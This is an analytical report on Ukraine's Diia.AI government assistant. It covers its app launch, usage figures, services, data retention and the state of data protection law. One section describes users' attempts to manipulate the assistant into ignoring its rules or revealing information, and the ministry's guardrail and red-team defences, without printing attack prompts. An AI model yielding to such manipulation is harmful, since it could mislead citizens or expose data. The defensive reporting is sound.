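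The ministry does write notices for individual parts of Diia. Its notice for Diia.Education, the platform's digital-literacy site, covers who owns and processes the data, where it is, what it consists of, why the site collects it, which third parties receive it and what rights the people concerned have. A similar notice for Diia.AI would answer several of the open questions about Google, including the company's role in processing messages.

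Anyone can read the British government's terms for its own assistant without logging in. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* states who runs the service and requires people to accept the terms before using the assistant in the GOV.UK app.

A notice should also cover what Diia itself keeps. In July 2026, *Just say your request*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, told users that the assistant saves all their text messages. It presumably saves them as typed, since a history full of labels would make little sense to users. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's claim that Diia stores no personal data, which dates from before the assistant, when Diia mainly displayed records from the registers. Olena's message would now remain in Diia with her name, address and tax number, even if Gemini never received them.

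The ministry's guide also says that an agent's memory of past conversations gives no right to keep personal data indefinitely, and it calls for separate time limits and automatic deletion where possible.

### Attempts to break the assistant

The Ministry of Digital Transformation said in October 2025 that Ukrainians had tried to "break" Diia.AI on the day of its release. Bornyakov put it more bluntly in May 2026, saying that people "just sat and attacked us".

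Bornyakov called a "very large part" of the portal's requests "phishing", apparently meaning attempts to get the assistant to reveal things or ignore its rules. dev.ua reported this as "the lion's share" of more than 6 million requests, a total that other figures contradict. Bornyakov gave no count of the attacks, and his examples, "Give me this" and "Tell me about that", could equally come from curious people testing a new chatbot. Many users tried to manipulate the assistant, but nobody has published reliable data on what share of requests this involved or said how often the attempts succeeded.

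The ministry responded with an additional protective layer, which dev.ua's English text calls a "Hard Rail", almost certainly a mistranslation of "guardrail". Diia.AI already had a guardrail when it opened, so the ministry either added another or replaced the original with something stronger. Bornyakov said the attacks had since subsided somewhat.

The new layer may be the one that Holomb, an engineer at the state enterprise Diia, described in his talk. His team built its own guardrail after finding that off-the-shelf filters had limitations and standard safety products were much less reliable in real use than in laboratory benchmarks. Having a large language model judge every message was too expensive at national scale, so the model examines only doubtful ones. According to Apolitical, the developers designed the protections against manipulation specifically for the Ukrainian language.

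A stricter guardrail lets less manipulation through but may also block legitimate requests. Someone reporting that a rocket hit their house uses some of the same words as someone making a threat, and such reports are routine in wartime Ukraine. Holomb presented the work as a trade-off, which seems fair, but his summary does not include rates for either wrongly blocked requests or missed manipulation.

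The damage a successful attack could do depends on what the assistant can access. Gemini does not receive register records, so tricking it should not expose anyone's income or property. Diia's software fetches data for the logged-in user, and as long as it never accepts a different identity from the model, users can obtain only their own records. On the portal, the worst likely result was an embarrassing or false statement from an official assistant. That could still help Russian propaganda, and Holomb's talk lists the information war among the conditions the system has to work in.

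The risk will grow as the assistant gains services that change things such as a business registration or a person's address. The ministry's guide places Diia.AI at level three on an autonomy scale from zero to five. At this level, a system acts within set rules while a person monitors it and can intervene. The guide calls for level-three systems to have alerts, a record of the agent's actions and a way to stop it.

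### Who has tested it

The ministry tested Diia.AI with an internal red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. By September 2025, the team had a test set of 50,000 to 60,000 messages, dev.ua reported, nearly as many as users sent in the assistant's first two weeks. The ministry has since used the same testing method on other Diia products. The ministry's cybersecurity division, which is separate from the developers and has its own deputy minister, also attacks the product teams' work as an independent tester would.

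Fedorov said that Diia constantly runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and that the ministry had published Diia's code. He was speaking about Diia as a whole, and it is unclear from the report whether either measure covers the assistant. No outside security test of Diia.AI appears to have been published.

Fedorov said the greatest danger to state systems came from hackers who try to reach senior administrators through their relatives' phones or email accounts. Masking and guardrails would not stop an intruder with an administrator's access from reading saved conversations, so it matters how long Diia keeps them and how many staff can open them.

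## The launch in the mobile app in May 2026

Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister, announced the app version of Diia.AI on 14 May 2026 at Mintsyfra Summit 2026. The assistant offered three services in the app: residence extracts for adults, residence extracts for children, and traffic fines. Some press reports, including razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen*, also listed the income certificate, but the ministry's announcement mentions it only as a service on the portal.

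### Open beta and the launch partners

To try the assistant, people updated the app, tapped an icon in the middle of the bottom panel and described what they needed. The Ministry of Digital Transformation called this release an open beta, as it had the portal version, and said the agent was "still learning". The ministry asked people to order the new services and test the assistant with all kinds of requests. Users could like or dislike a reply and comment on it in the chat.

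The beta label applied to the assistant, and nothing in the announcement suggests that extracts ordered during the test were less valid. As razomua.media pointed out, open betas are normal for AI products but unusual for government services, where a mistake can make someone miss a deadline or a payment. The same article reported a promise of more services within a few weeks. Koval was more cautious in June, telling RBC-Ukraine that the list would grow gradually and that the priority was to collect feedback.

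The ministry also published advice for users, which Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates* reported on 20 May. It suggested being specific. Someone who writes "I'm a veteran and want to start my own business" should hear about grants for veterans, but might not after a general question about starting a business. The ministry also told users never to send bank card numbers, passport numbers or medical diagnoses. This would be awkward for someone asking about a disability benefit, whose diagnosis may be the most relevant fact.

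Annette Kroeber-Riel, Google's vice president of government affairs and public policy for Europe, called the launch "a revolution in communication between the state and the citizen". The ministry said two foreign aid programmes provided expert support: UK DIGIT (Digitalization for Growth, Integrity and Transparency), funded by UK International Development and run by the Eurasia Foundation, and the Swiss-Ukrainian EGAP programme, run by the Eastern Europe Foundation. The announcement gives no amounts for either programme and does not mention what Ukraine pays Google.

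EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones* nearly duplicates the ministry's announcement, and much of the press coverage repeats the announcement too. Most descriptions of the three services therefore come from the ministry and Diia's press service, and they explain how each service should work when nothing goes wrong.

### Why the app was the harder step

In October 2025, Ovcharenko had called the app "the biggest challenge", mainly because it has far more users than the portal. If a quarter of the app's 22 million users sent one request a month, the assistant would receive 5.5 million requests a month, about 18 times what he then expected on the portal.

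According to Koval, 100,000 people used the assistant in its first 24 hours in the app, about 23 times as many as on its first day on the portal. It reportedly passed a million users about a week later.

More users increase the load on both Google's cloud, which runs the model, and the state-run registers, which must process a request every time someone orders an extract. The ministry can presumably buy more cloud capacity as the number of messages grows.

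People had rarely ordered documents through the assistant on the portal. By March 2026, they had ordered and received just over 6,000 certificates through the chat, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about 30 a day since the September launch. Bornyakov had said at the summit that 350,000 people had tried the assistant, according to glavnoe.in.ua. In its report on his talk the day after the app launch, dev.ua gave over 350,000 as the number of certificates, almost certainly confusing users with certificates.

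The registers already handled requests for all the services chosen for the app, because Diia offered them through its menus. Ordering an extract by chat instead of through the menu adds no extra register query. The additional load would come from people who ordered a document just to see whether the assistant could produce it, as the ministry had invited them to do.

### A residence extract for an adult

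A residence extract confirms where a person is registered as living. Ukrainians may need one when they apply for a job, open a bank account or use a public service, according to the Eastern Europe Foundation's *A new service has appeared* (2022). 112.ua's *How Ukrainians Can Prove Their Address in 2026* also lists signing up with a family doctor and getting state legal aid. The electronic version has the same legal weight as the paper one and carries a QR code that an office can scan to check the document against the register.

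The extract was one of the portal's most popular services at the beginning of 2025, which fitted the plan to start with the most requested services. It was also well established, as the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine (2022) had announced it for the portal in June 2022 and the app had offered it in beta that autumn. The State Migration Service's information system produces the document using the state's data-exchange system.

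Users could already order a residence extract in the app in three steps. According to the State Migration Service's *"Certificate of registration" is no longer needed*, they opened "Services", found the extract under "References and extracts", and ordered it. The system processed the application in a few minutes, and the user could then download a PDF.

In the chat, the user writes "I need an extract". The assistant asks whom the document is for, the user selects a person, and a downloadable file appears in the conversation. The ministry promised this "in minutes" in its announcement and within seconds in its later advice. Even if it takes seconds, the user saves only a few minutes. The chat helps most when people don't know where to look in the menu or that the document the bank wants is called a residence extract.

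Neither route works if the register has no entry for the person. Anyone whose entry is missing or wrong has to correct the data first. Diia has a separate service for this, which more than 100,000 people had used, according to EGAP's *Over 100,000 Ukrainians have updated their residence data via Diia*. Users start in the app's menu and then go to the portal to submit an application. This service was not among the three the assistant could provide at launch.

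### A residence extract for a child

Parents need the child's extract when the child starts kindergarten or school, Fedorov told UNN. It can also save time when they prepare documents to take the child abroad, as many Ukrainian families have had to do since 2022.

The app offered the child's residence register extract before the portal did. When the portal added it in March 2023, parents had to enter the series and number of the child's birth certificate, according to the Eastern Europe Foundation's *Child's residence register extract* (2023).

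In the new chat, parents can tick the child they need the extract for, or tick all their children and request the extracts with one order, Dovhaniuk reported in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application*.

With the tick boxes, parents also do not need to type a child's name. Diia's own software can match the choice to the right record, which is safer than relying on masking to find the name in a message.

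### A traffic fine

Drivers could look up and pay fines in Diia long before the assistant was added. They opened "Services", then "Driver", then "Traffic fines", and chose a fine from the unpaid list (Ostafiichuk, 2025, *New "Actions" feature*). They could pay by card, Apple Pay or Google Pay. Since January 2025, the app has also shown photo and video evidence for speed-camera fines.

The assistant shows a notice of the fine in the chat, with the date, amount and details of the violation. The driver taps a button to pay and gets the receipt in the same chat. If the car is registered to someone else, the person who was driving can accept responsibility or appeal in the chat, according to the ministry.

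A prompt notice can save the driver money. In January 2025, according to UNN's *Diya adds photos and videos of road violations to auto-fixation fines*, the fine was 340 hryvnias for exceeding the speed limit by more than 20 km/h and 1,700 hryvnias for exceeding it by more than 50 km/h. Drivers paid half if they settled within ten banking days of receiving the decision. The ministry did not explain in its launch announcement whether a notice in the chat starts that period.

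Showing fines in the app also has a security benefit, because fraudsters send Ukrainians fake fines with links to payment pages. In June 2026, InternetUA reported a police warning that the patrol police never send notices of fines to mobile phones, and that people should check and pay fines only through official services, including Diia. A notice inside the app is easier to trust than a text message, if drivers open Diia themselves and not through a link that supposedly leads there.

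### How much the agent does by itself

In the Ministry of Digital Transformation's announcement, Bornyakov promised that people would only have to describe a task in ordinary words and the agent would do "all the complex work". At launch, the agent covered three services.

| | Adult's extract | Child's extract | Traffic fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts it | The user, by asking | The parent, by asking | A new fine in the register |
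| Who or what chooses the service | Gemini | Gemini | Probably a fixed rule in Diia's software |
| Who or what decides the content | The residence register | The residence register | The police set the fine; the driver decides how to respond |
| Who confirms | The user, by selecting a person | The parent, by ticking one or more children | The driver, by tapping the pay button |
| Who pays | No payment step described | No payment step described | The driver |

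The assistant helps with the two extracts when asked, much as it helped with income certificates on the portal. Before the system produces an extract, the user selects a person, which gives anyone who wanted a different document a chance to notice the mistake. This is an improvement on the process in published descriptions of the portal, which mention no confirmation.

Of the three services, only the fine starts without a request, so the ministry's claim that the agent works "proactively" depends on it. Sending the notice hardly requires a language model. Before the assistant reached the app, Diia had introduced a similar service for parking fines in seven cities. dev.ua's *You can pay parking fines at "Diia"* explains that the app pulls these fines from the register and notifies the driver immediately. The state enterprise that helped build the service described the same process in INFOTECH's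 *Parking fines are now available in the Diia and the Driver's Dashboard*, without mentioning AI.

At launch, the language model and the proactive behaviour were largely separate. The model interpreted people's requests for extracts, while the unrequested notices of fines could come from ordinary software, without any decision by the model. Putting both in one chat still has some value, since a driver who receives a fine can presumably ask there how to appeal.

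Sending the notice of a fine comes closest to the ministry's stricter definition of an agent, which requires working without constant human input, but the task ends there unless the driver acts. The two extracts fit well with the broader definition of an agent as a model that can act.

The ministry's advice to users went further, giving the example of a person who writes "I need to get a subsidy", after which the AI would handle "all the bureaucratic work". Subsidies were not among the three services, so at launch this person would have received an explanation of how to apply and had to complete the application themselves. Diia's announcement on Telegram was more accurate. It called the assistant an agent that "helps perform actions" and listed informing people about fines among its functions, according to ForkLog's *AI Agent Introduced in Ukraine's Diia App* (2026).

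The launch version supplied a link for paying fines, and automatic payment was still only planned in July, according to Ukrainianwall.com's *More than 5 million Ukrainians in Diia.AI* (2026). The headline of dev.ua's *Diya.AI has appeared in smartphones* had claimed that the agent could already pay fines.

There are good reasons to leave payment to the car's owner. The camera records the car, and the owner may not have been driving. An agent that paid as soon as the fine appeared would secure the discount, but the owner might not look at the photograph until after the agent had paid.

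## What the user figures count, from the first million onwards

Diia.AI gained a million users within a week of its launch in the app, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026). By mid-July the total had passed 5.5 million, but only about one in five users had held what the ministry calls an active dialogue with the assistant.

Most of the 2026 counts come from officials. Koval gave RBC-Ukraine figures for the first day and the first two weeks. Roman Kyslyi, who heads the ministry's AI centre, gave the July totals in a Ukrinform interview that Ukrainianwall.com summarised. Oksana Ferchuk, who became minister that summer, published the most recent count in her RBC-Ukraine column on 9 November. Bornyakov announced more than 350,000 users and around 2 million messages for the portal at the May summit, according to glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national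 AI agent for public services* (2026).

Two of the totals are less directly sourced. razomua.media gives no source for the first million, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* attributes its figure to the ministry without naming a document. Both totals are plausible because they fit between the counts from Koval and Kyslyi.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Count | What the source says people did | Share of that version's users | Source |
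|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Portal | Over 350,000 | Tested the assistant and sent about 2 million messages | 5% | glavnoe.in.ua |
| 15 May | App | 100,000 | Used it in the first 24 hours | 0.4% | RBC-Ukraine |
| About 21 May | App | 1 million | Used it | 4% | razomua.media |
| About 28 May | App | Almost 2 million | Used it | 8% | RBC-Ukraine |
| Mid-June | App | 3 million | Used it to generate records and pay fines | 12.5% | EconoTimes |
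| Mid-July | App | Over 5.5 million | Were "served", over 1 million of them in active dialogue | 23% | Ukrainianwall.com |
| Mid-July | Portal | 400,000 | Used it | 6% | Ukrainianwall.com |
| 100 days to early November | Not specified | 3.7 million | Were "helped" | 15%, if all used the app | Ferchuk |

The shares are based on 24 million app users and 7 million portal users, the approximate totals razomua.media gave in May. The 5 million in Ukrainianwall.com's headline is 21% of that app total. Diia's total includes people who logged in once and never came back, so the assistant has reached a larger share of those who still use the app.

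Ferchuk's 3.7 million is lower than the July total because it covers only 100 days. It probably includes many people who had used the assistant before August. The running total would still be near 5.5 million if all 3.7 million had used it before then, and above 9 million if they were all new.

### Conflicting figures for the portal

The figure of 350,000 certificates in dev.ua's report on Bornyakov's DOU Day talk is almost certainly the portal's number of users. According to Kyslyi, people had received only a little over 8,000 income certificates through the chat by mid-July.

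The 6 million requests in the same report are harder to explain, since they are three times the number of messages Bornyakov had announced the day before. Bornyakov's 2 million figure has better support, because EconoTimes cites a June ministry update that repeated it. It also roughly fits Ovcharenko's statement in October 2025 that the portal was heading for 300,000 requests a month. At that rate, the assistant would have received about 2.5 million requests by mid-May.

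The 6 million figure may count automated steps rather than messages. One message can trigger several steps, such as the guardrail's check and the call to Gemini, and a technical log might record each as a request. Alternatively, the 2 million figure may exclude messages that the guardrail blocked. The guardrail would then have blocked 4 million of the 6 million messages, which would match dev.ua's claim that most requests were attacks. The ministry does not seem to have explained the difference, so 2 million is the safer figure to use.

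Two million messages from 350,000 people is an average of almost six each, up from about three in the first two weeks after the portal launch. Some people must have held longer conversations or come back, but the average doesn't show how many.

Adding the portal and app totals would overstate the number of people who have used Diia.AI, because anyone who has tried both versions is probably counted twice. At a hearing of parliament's digital transformation committee on 20 August, one of Ferchuk's team explained that the two versions are separate chats with different architectures. The ministry wants to replace them with one assistant that keeps track of a request wherever the person makes it.

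### What counts as a user

The ministry's announcements do not define a user of Diia.AI. The word could refer to anyone who:

- opened the chat
- received a notice from the assistant
- wrote to the assistant
- completed a service

Kyslyi's July figures are the best guide to which of these the ministry counts. Of the 5.5 million people the assistant had "served" in the app, about 4.5 million had not held an active dialogue with it. Some presumably tapped the icon, read the greeting and left.

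Others may not have gone looking for the assistant, because notices of traffic fines appear in the chat automatically. If the software records every recipient as a person served, drivers could be counted as Diia.AI users just for receiving a notice. The notice may still be useful, since the driver can pay the fine from it without typing anything. So the 4.5 million could include both people who completed a service and people who only looked.

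"Active dialogue" is vague too. It might mean a single message, or an exchange of several.

The first million in May probably also included people who never wrote to the assistant. If it had counted only people who did, hardly anyone new would have written to the assistant over the next eight weeks, while the overall total grew by 4.5 million. At July's ratio, about 180,000 of the first million would have had an active dialogue. The real number may be higher, because people who try a service in its first week tend to be curious about it.

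Press reports sometimes describe more use than the counts support. Koval told RBC-Ukraine that the assistant had "almost 2 million users", but the outlet's summary of the interview said it had already helped 2 million Ukrainians. EconoTimes wrote that 3 million citizens used the agent "to generate records and pay fines" in its first month. That is hard to believe, because Ferchuk reported that Ukrainians used Diia's services over 32 million times in her first 100 days, or about 10 million a month. If 3 million people had each completed a service in the chat, the assistant's three services would have accounted for almost a third of that monthly rate.

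razomua.media's article on the first million also reports that the help desk's support consultant, a separate system, had helped almost 900,000 people, a total that is easily mistaken for Diia.AI's.

### Why a new button gathers users quickly

razomua.media says that Diia.AI reached a million users faster than any earlier digital service from the ministry. It had a large audience from the start. Diia had 1.2 million daily users, according to dev.ua's *1.2 million daily users and over 160 digital services*, a year-end review. That adds up to at least 8.4 million visits a week. If one visit in eight led someone to tap the new icon, and nobody tapped it twice, the assistant would have had a million users within seven days.

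The 100,000 people who used Diia.AI in the first 24 hours equalled about a twelfth of Diia's usual daily users. They had already installed the app, and many would have noticed the new icon when they opened it to show a passport or driving licence.

The assistant took more than eight months to reach 5% of users through the portal, but only a week to reach 4% through the app. The difference reflects how often people open the app more than any improvement in the assistant.

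Comparing it with the ministry's earlier services is also a little unfair to those services. Only people with a car to register have a reason to use a car registration service, but anyone can try a chatbot, and the ministry encouraged people to do so.

Based on the published totals, the app version gained about 140,000 users a day in its first two weeks and about 60,000 a day over the next two and a half weeks. From mid-June to mid-July, the rate rose to nearly 80,000 a day. These rates are rough because the totals are rounded. Still, growth driven by curiosity alone would normally keep slowing. Notices of fines might explain part of the increase, since they go to different drivers every day.

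Ferchuk's later count works out at 37,000 people a day, even though it may include people who had used the assistant before, so interest has probably fallen since the launch. But if her count uses the same definition as Kyslyi's, the assistant still reached more than a million people a month in the autumn.

### What would show that the assistant is useful

The user totals matter because Diia.AI can only help the people it reaches. Judging whether it is useful also requires knowing how often people get what they came for, whether they return, and how much time it saves them and government staff. The ministry has published little of this information.

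| Measure | Portal | App |
|---|---|---|
| People who held an active dialogue | None published | Over 1 million by mid-July |
| Completed services | Over 8,000 income certificates by mid-July | None published |
| Repeat use | None published | None published |
| Failed requests | None published | None published |
| User satisfaction | Above 80% in the initial rollout | None published |
| Users' time saved | Projection only: over 1 million hours a year | No separate figure |
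| Staff time saved | Projection only: 30% fewer enquiries for staff | No separate figure |

The certificates are the only completed services in these figures. By July the portal's assistant had delivered one for every 50 users, down from about one for every 35 at the end of September 2025. Orders seem to have slowed in 2026, with about 2,000 between March and mid-July.

This shows that the number of users can be very different from the number of completed services. It does not mean that the assistant failed the other 49 users, because most people do not need an income certificate at any given moment, and the total leaves out everyone who came for advice or to check a register entry.

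In the app, Diia could easily count the extracts people order and the fines they pay through the chat, because each one leaves a record. It could also measure repeat use, since everyone is logged in.

The satisfaction score from Apolitical predates the app version, but the ministry could update it using ratings from users. When the portal added voice conversations in July, users could like or dislike each spoken answer and add a comment, according to InternetUA's *Voice assistant in Diia.AI* (2026). The app's chat has similar buttons. Ratings would still be an imperfect measure, because a person may like an answer that later turns out to be wrong.

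At the August committee hearing, Ferchuk said the ministry would judge its AI work at the end of 2027 mainly by Ukraine's rise in rankings of readiness to use AI, particularly in the public sector. Those rankings cover much more than Diia.AI, and Ukraine could rise in them even if its citizens didn't find the assistant useful.

Kyslyi writes in RBC-Ukraine's *The era of AI agents* that Consult, a British government tool for working with documents, has already saved thousands of hours of administrative work and more than £500,000. For Diia.AI, Apolitical gives only projections, which it says will need to be confirmed as use grows.

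Apolitical does not explain how it arrived at a million hours a year. The income certificates could account for only a tiny part of that, because 8,000 certificates would save 8,000 hours even if each one saved a full hour. If a typical service in the chat saves five minutes, people would have to complete 12 million a year to save a million hours. That is about a tenth of all uses of Diia's services at the rate Ferchuk reported. It is a lot for an assistant that launched in the app with three services, but not impossible if it takes over many more.

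Advice could contribute to the time saved too. A million hours a year is 11 minutes for each of the app's 5.5 million users, and one clear answer might save someone that much searching. If only the million people who held an active dialogue are counted, it is an hour each, which is harder to believe.

The projected 30% cut in enquiries that need staff is hard to check because Apolitical does not say which staff it means. If it means Diia's help desk, the support consultant was already closing more than 90% of requests without an operator by early 2026, so any further fall could be due to either the consultant or the assistant. If it means staff in government offices generally, the ministry would need to know how many people used to phone or visit those offices with questions that the assistant now answers.

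## Errors, appeals and data protection law

When Diia.AI reached its first million users in the mobile app, razomua.media asked who would check the agent's work if it made a mistake in a certificate or gave the wrong status for a document. The outlet pointed out that the ministry was publishing figures on reach and speed but no error rate or appeals procedure. The ministry does not appear to have published either since. Users can dislike a reply in the chat, but this doesn't oblige anyone to answer them or correct the mistake.

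Ukraine has no legally binding standards for how public bodies manage high-risk AI systems, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in the Ukrainian government. A user harmed by a mistake therefore has to rely on general laws about state bodies and personal data, and how much these laws help depends on the kind of mistake.

### What a user can do about a mistake

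The remedy is clearest when a register contains a wrong entry, such as an income figure that is too low. The ministry cannot correct it from the chat, but Ukraine's personal data protection act lets people see what data a public body holds on them and demand that it correct false data. If the body refuses, they can go to court or complain to the parliamentary Commissioner for Human Rights, usually called the Ombudsman. In August 2026 the Ombudsman's office published a guide on the news site LB.ua explaining these rights and how to make a complaint.

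Gemini may also choose the wrong service. A wrong extract does little harm, but a user mistakenly registered as a sole trader would have to cancel the registration and might owe tax in the meantime. The user would most obviously complain to the ministry, since its software would have submitted the application, but the ministry could reply that the user had tapped a button to confirm. A confirmation step shifts some responsibility onto users, which is fair only if the screen clearly shows what is about to happen.

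The personal data act also gives people a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. This right probably does not cover an unwanted extract, which changes nobody's legal position. It might cover an unwanted registration, though the ministry could argue that the user's tap made it a human decision.

Wrong advice is the hardest mistake to remedy, and most people seem to use the assistant for advice. For example, the assistant might give the owner of a damaged flat the wrong conditions for compensation, and the commission that handles claims might then reject the application. The owner can challenge the rejection, but the challenge should fail because the commission applied the actual rules correctly.

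The owner could instead sue the state for the loss. Ukraine's Civil Code makes the state liable for harm that its bodies cause through unlawful decisions, actions or inaction, even when those bodies are not at fault. The owner would have to persuade a court that a sentence written by Gemini was an unlawful action by the ministry, and that relying on it caused the loss. The ministry would probably respond that it had told users the assistant was "still learning" and had released it as an open beta.

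Such a case would also need evidence of what the assistant said, because it might answer the same question differently the next day. The assistant saves users' text messages, and if it also saves its replies, the owner could use them as proof. Deleting conversations early would be better for privacy but would destroy that evidence.

A complaint is more realistic than a lawsuit for most people. Ukrainian authorities normally have a month to answer a complaint, which is too long for someone with a deadline next week, so Diia's help desk may be more useful. The ministry could improve on both by adding a button that sends a disputed conversation to staff, who would have to reply within a few days. The ministry would still need to decide whether the state should honour wrong advice, for example by extending a deadline that a user missed because of it.

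### The 2010 act and its supervisor

Ukraine passed its personal data protection act in 2010. According to a recent assessment by a coalition of civil society groups, the act is outdated and does not address many of the risks of electronic services. ZMINA, a human rights centre and partner in the assessment, summarises it in *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026).

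CCL's *Protecting personal data, information, and communication privacy* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Civil Liberties, lists the gaps in more detail. The act has no clear limits on how long an organisation may store data, no right to be forgotten and no rules on profiling. Two further gaps are especially relevant to Diia.AI:

- The act does not require a data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation studies the risks to people before it starts processing their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one when the risk is likely to be high. An assistant that invites millions of people to describe their problems to the state would very probably need one.
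- The act does not apply to foreign companies that process Ukrainians' data. If masking missed someone's name and Google misused it, that person would have to pursue the ministry.

The Ombudsman supervises compliance with the act. The office can inspect an organisation and order it to correct a violation, but it cannot impose a fine. To seek a fine, it must draw up a formal record of the offence and send it to a court, and Ukraine's courts are overloaded.

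In 2025, according to ZMINA, the office received 2,262 appeals about personal data, of which 1,422 alleged unlawful processing. It carried out 98 inspections and issued 75 orders to correct violations. It drew up no records of administrative offences, so organisations that mishandled data faced little risk of a fine. Material that it passed to investigators led to 35 entries in the national register of criminal investigations.

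Appeals to the Ombudsman have risen throughout 2025 and 2026, but parliament has not passed a law to strengthen the office's powers, according to ZMINA's *Shadow report for European Commission highlights gaps in ombudsman legislation in Ukraine* (2026). Besides personal data, the office handles human rights complaints of every kind during a war. CCL says the office lacks the resources to supervise data protection across the country.

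### The European Commission's finding and the stalled bills

The European Commission assesses each candidate for EU membership once a year. Its *Ukraine 2025 Report* (2025) found that Ukraine had made "no progress" in bringing its data protection legislation into line with EU law. The Commission was assessing legislation and did not accuse Diia of mishandling data, though critics of the platform have often quoted the finding.

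According to *List of EU requirements for Ukraine's accession*, which relays a February 2026 report by Ukrainska Pravda, Ukraine must also adopt a data protection law that matches EU rules to join the EU, even if Brussels agrees to a faster route.

According to Ukrinform, the Commission published its next report, covering the year to September, on 4 November 2026. The 2010 data protection act was still in force at the end of October, and the two bills meant to reform the system had not become law.

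Bill 8153 would rewrite the act along the lines of the GDPR and require foreign companies to appoint a representative in Ukraine. Parliament passed it at first reading in November 2024. In June 2026 it was still preparing the bill for its second reading, according to Ukrainianwall.com. The site also reported a warning from the lawyer Tetiana Kozachenko that the bill could restrict photography and filming in public places and so hamper journalists and public scrutiny of officials. Such objections may partly explain the delay.

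Bill 6177 would create a National Commission for Personal Data Protection and Access to Public Information to take over supervision. It has not advanced since it was introduced in 2021. The two bills depend on each other, because stronger rights would not help people much if the supervisor still could not fine anyone.

Parliament has acted faster on criminal law. In September 2026 it criminalised collecting, storing or using personal data to take other people's property. The measure is aimed at fraudulent call centres, 24 Kanal's *Prison for collecting other people's bank data* (2026) reported. In late October the speaker, Ruslan Stefanchuk, asked for urgent work on bill 10242, which would punish people who distribute restricted data from state registers. Parliament had failed to pass that bill in December 2024.

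According to Zakon i Biznes's *Up to 5 years for distributing data from registers* (2026), the latest published version of bill 10242 sets a prison term of two to five years for distributing register data under martial law. Media organisations object that it could cover journalism, because it counts sharing data for free as distribution and exempts only whistleblowers who follow the procedure in the anti-corruption law. The bill could also make leaks harder to expose, since a source may need to show a journalist some of the data to prove the leak happened.

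These measures may deter thieves and corrupt officials, but they do not make anyone responsible for checking whether a ministry collects too much data or protects it well.

### The alleged Diia database of September 2025

An archive named diia_users_db_2025.zip appeared online less than three weeks after Diia.AI opened on the portal. Oleksandr Fedienko, a member of parliament and cybersecurity expert, said in glavnoe.in.ua's *Archive with 20 Million Rows of Ukrainians' Personal Data Appears Online* (2025) that it held about 20 million rows, that part of it was circulating freely, and that someone was selling the full version. Diia had over 22 million users at the time, so the number of rows made the file's name look plausible.

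The ministry denied that the data had come from Diia, and Fedienko's preliminary checks partly support the denial. The file included people who had never used the app and so would not appear in a copy of Diia's user list. He suspected that someone had combined data from several financial institutions and from registers connected to the tax authorities. He added that much of the data was already available elsewhere, but that gathering it in one file made it more dangerous.

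Most of the data seemed to run to 31 December 2024, with some entries from early 2025. If those dates are right, the file cannot contain conversations with Diia.AI, which did not exist yet.

But the checks do not rule out a leak from another public body. Diia also draws on tax registers, so the ministry's statement that Diia had not leaked could be true even if some of the rows came from one of those registers. It makes little difference to people whose phone and tax numbers are for sale which public body lost them. Registers are also a known target for attackers. In December 2024 a cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice put state registers out of action, and that ministry did not restore services until 20 January, according to CCL.

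Nobody seems to have publicly established where the data came from. Under the GDPR, the organisation that lost it would have had to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach. Ukrainian law has no equivalent requirement, so the organisation did not have to report the breach.

### Can anyone check the official assurances?

The cybersecurity specialist Kostiantyn Korsun, a persistent critic of Diia, thinks the government's statements about security are impossible to verify because there is no regulator. He says in *Ukraine Made No Progress on Personal Data Protection Despite EU Requirements* that only an independent authority could assess how well the state protects its registers and whether it collects too much data about its citizens. He wants the head of that authority to be protected from dismissal at will by the president or a minister. He also notes that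 857 complaints in 2024 led to only two sanctions, and that the government officially acknowledged no leaks.

Korsun goes further and claims that a real data protection authority would have shut Diia down or never let it launch. This is much less convincing, because several EU countries offer digital documents in a state app while having independent authorities under the GDPR. Such an authority would be more likely to require changes to Diia than to close it.

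The ministry has answered doubts about security mainly on technical grounds, saying that Diia stores no personal data. CCL, which is otherwise critical, accepts that description of the platform, though it does not hold for the assistant, which saves messages. The ministry also has an internal red team and pays outsiders who report security flaws. The government told the OECD that it was planning an independent regulator to supervise the whole digital sector.

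These are reasonable answers to some of the criticism. A breach exposes less data when a platform holds little, and outside researchers do find flaws. But the red team works for the ministry, and rewarding people for finding flaws does not show how much data the state keeps or why.

An authority with the right powers could settle several questions about Diia.AI quite quickly. It could inspect a sample of what Gemini received to see how often masking failed, check the caching settings in the ministry's Google account, and find out how many staff can open saved conversations. None of this would require publishing anything useful to an attacker.

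The ministry can budget and contract for security audits before a new regulator exists. Creating the regulator requires a law that parliament has left untouched since 2021. CCL says that the platform has had no independent security audit and recommends regular audits of both Diia and Trembita, with the results published except for details that would endanger security. It is particularly worried about Trembita because so many services depend on that exchange system.

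### The planned AI law

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine describes a two-stage plan for regulating AI. Voluntary commitments and guidance were to prepare companies and the future regulator, and a law analogous to the EU's AI Act would follow. In June 2025 Fedorov said that Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to require strict regulation, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025).

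Ukraine's bid to join the EU has since limited his successors' options. In March 2026 the European Commission made aligning AI legislation with EU law a condition of membership, and in April Ukraine approved a national programme that provides for a separate AI law, as Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* reported. The ministry announced in June that the period of self-regulation was ending. By then a working group under a parliamentary committee had met for the first time, according to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). dev.ua reported that the group was to draft the law during 2026.

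*Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026) links the ministry's gradual approach partly to uncertainty about the AI Act, which the EU was revising. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

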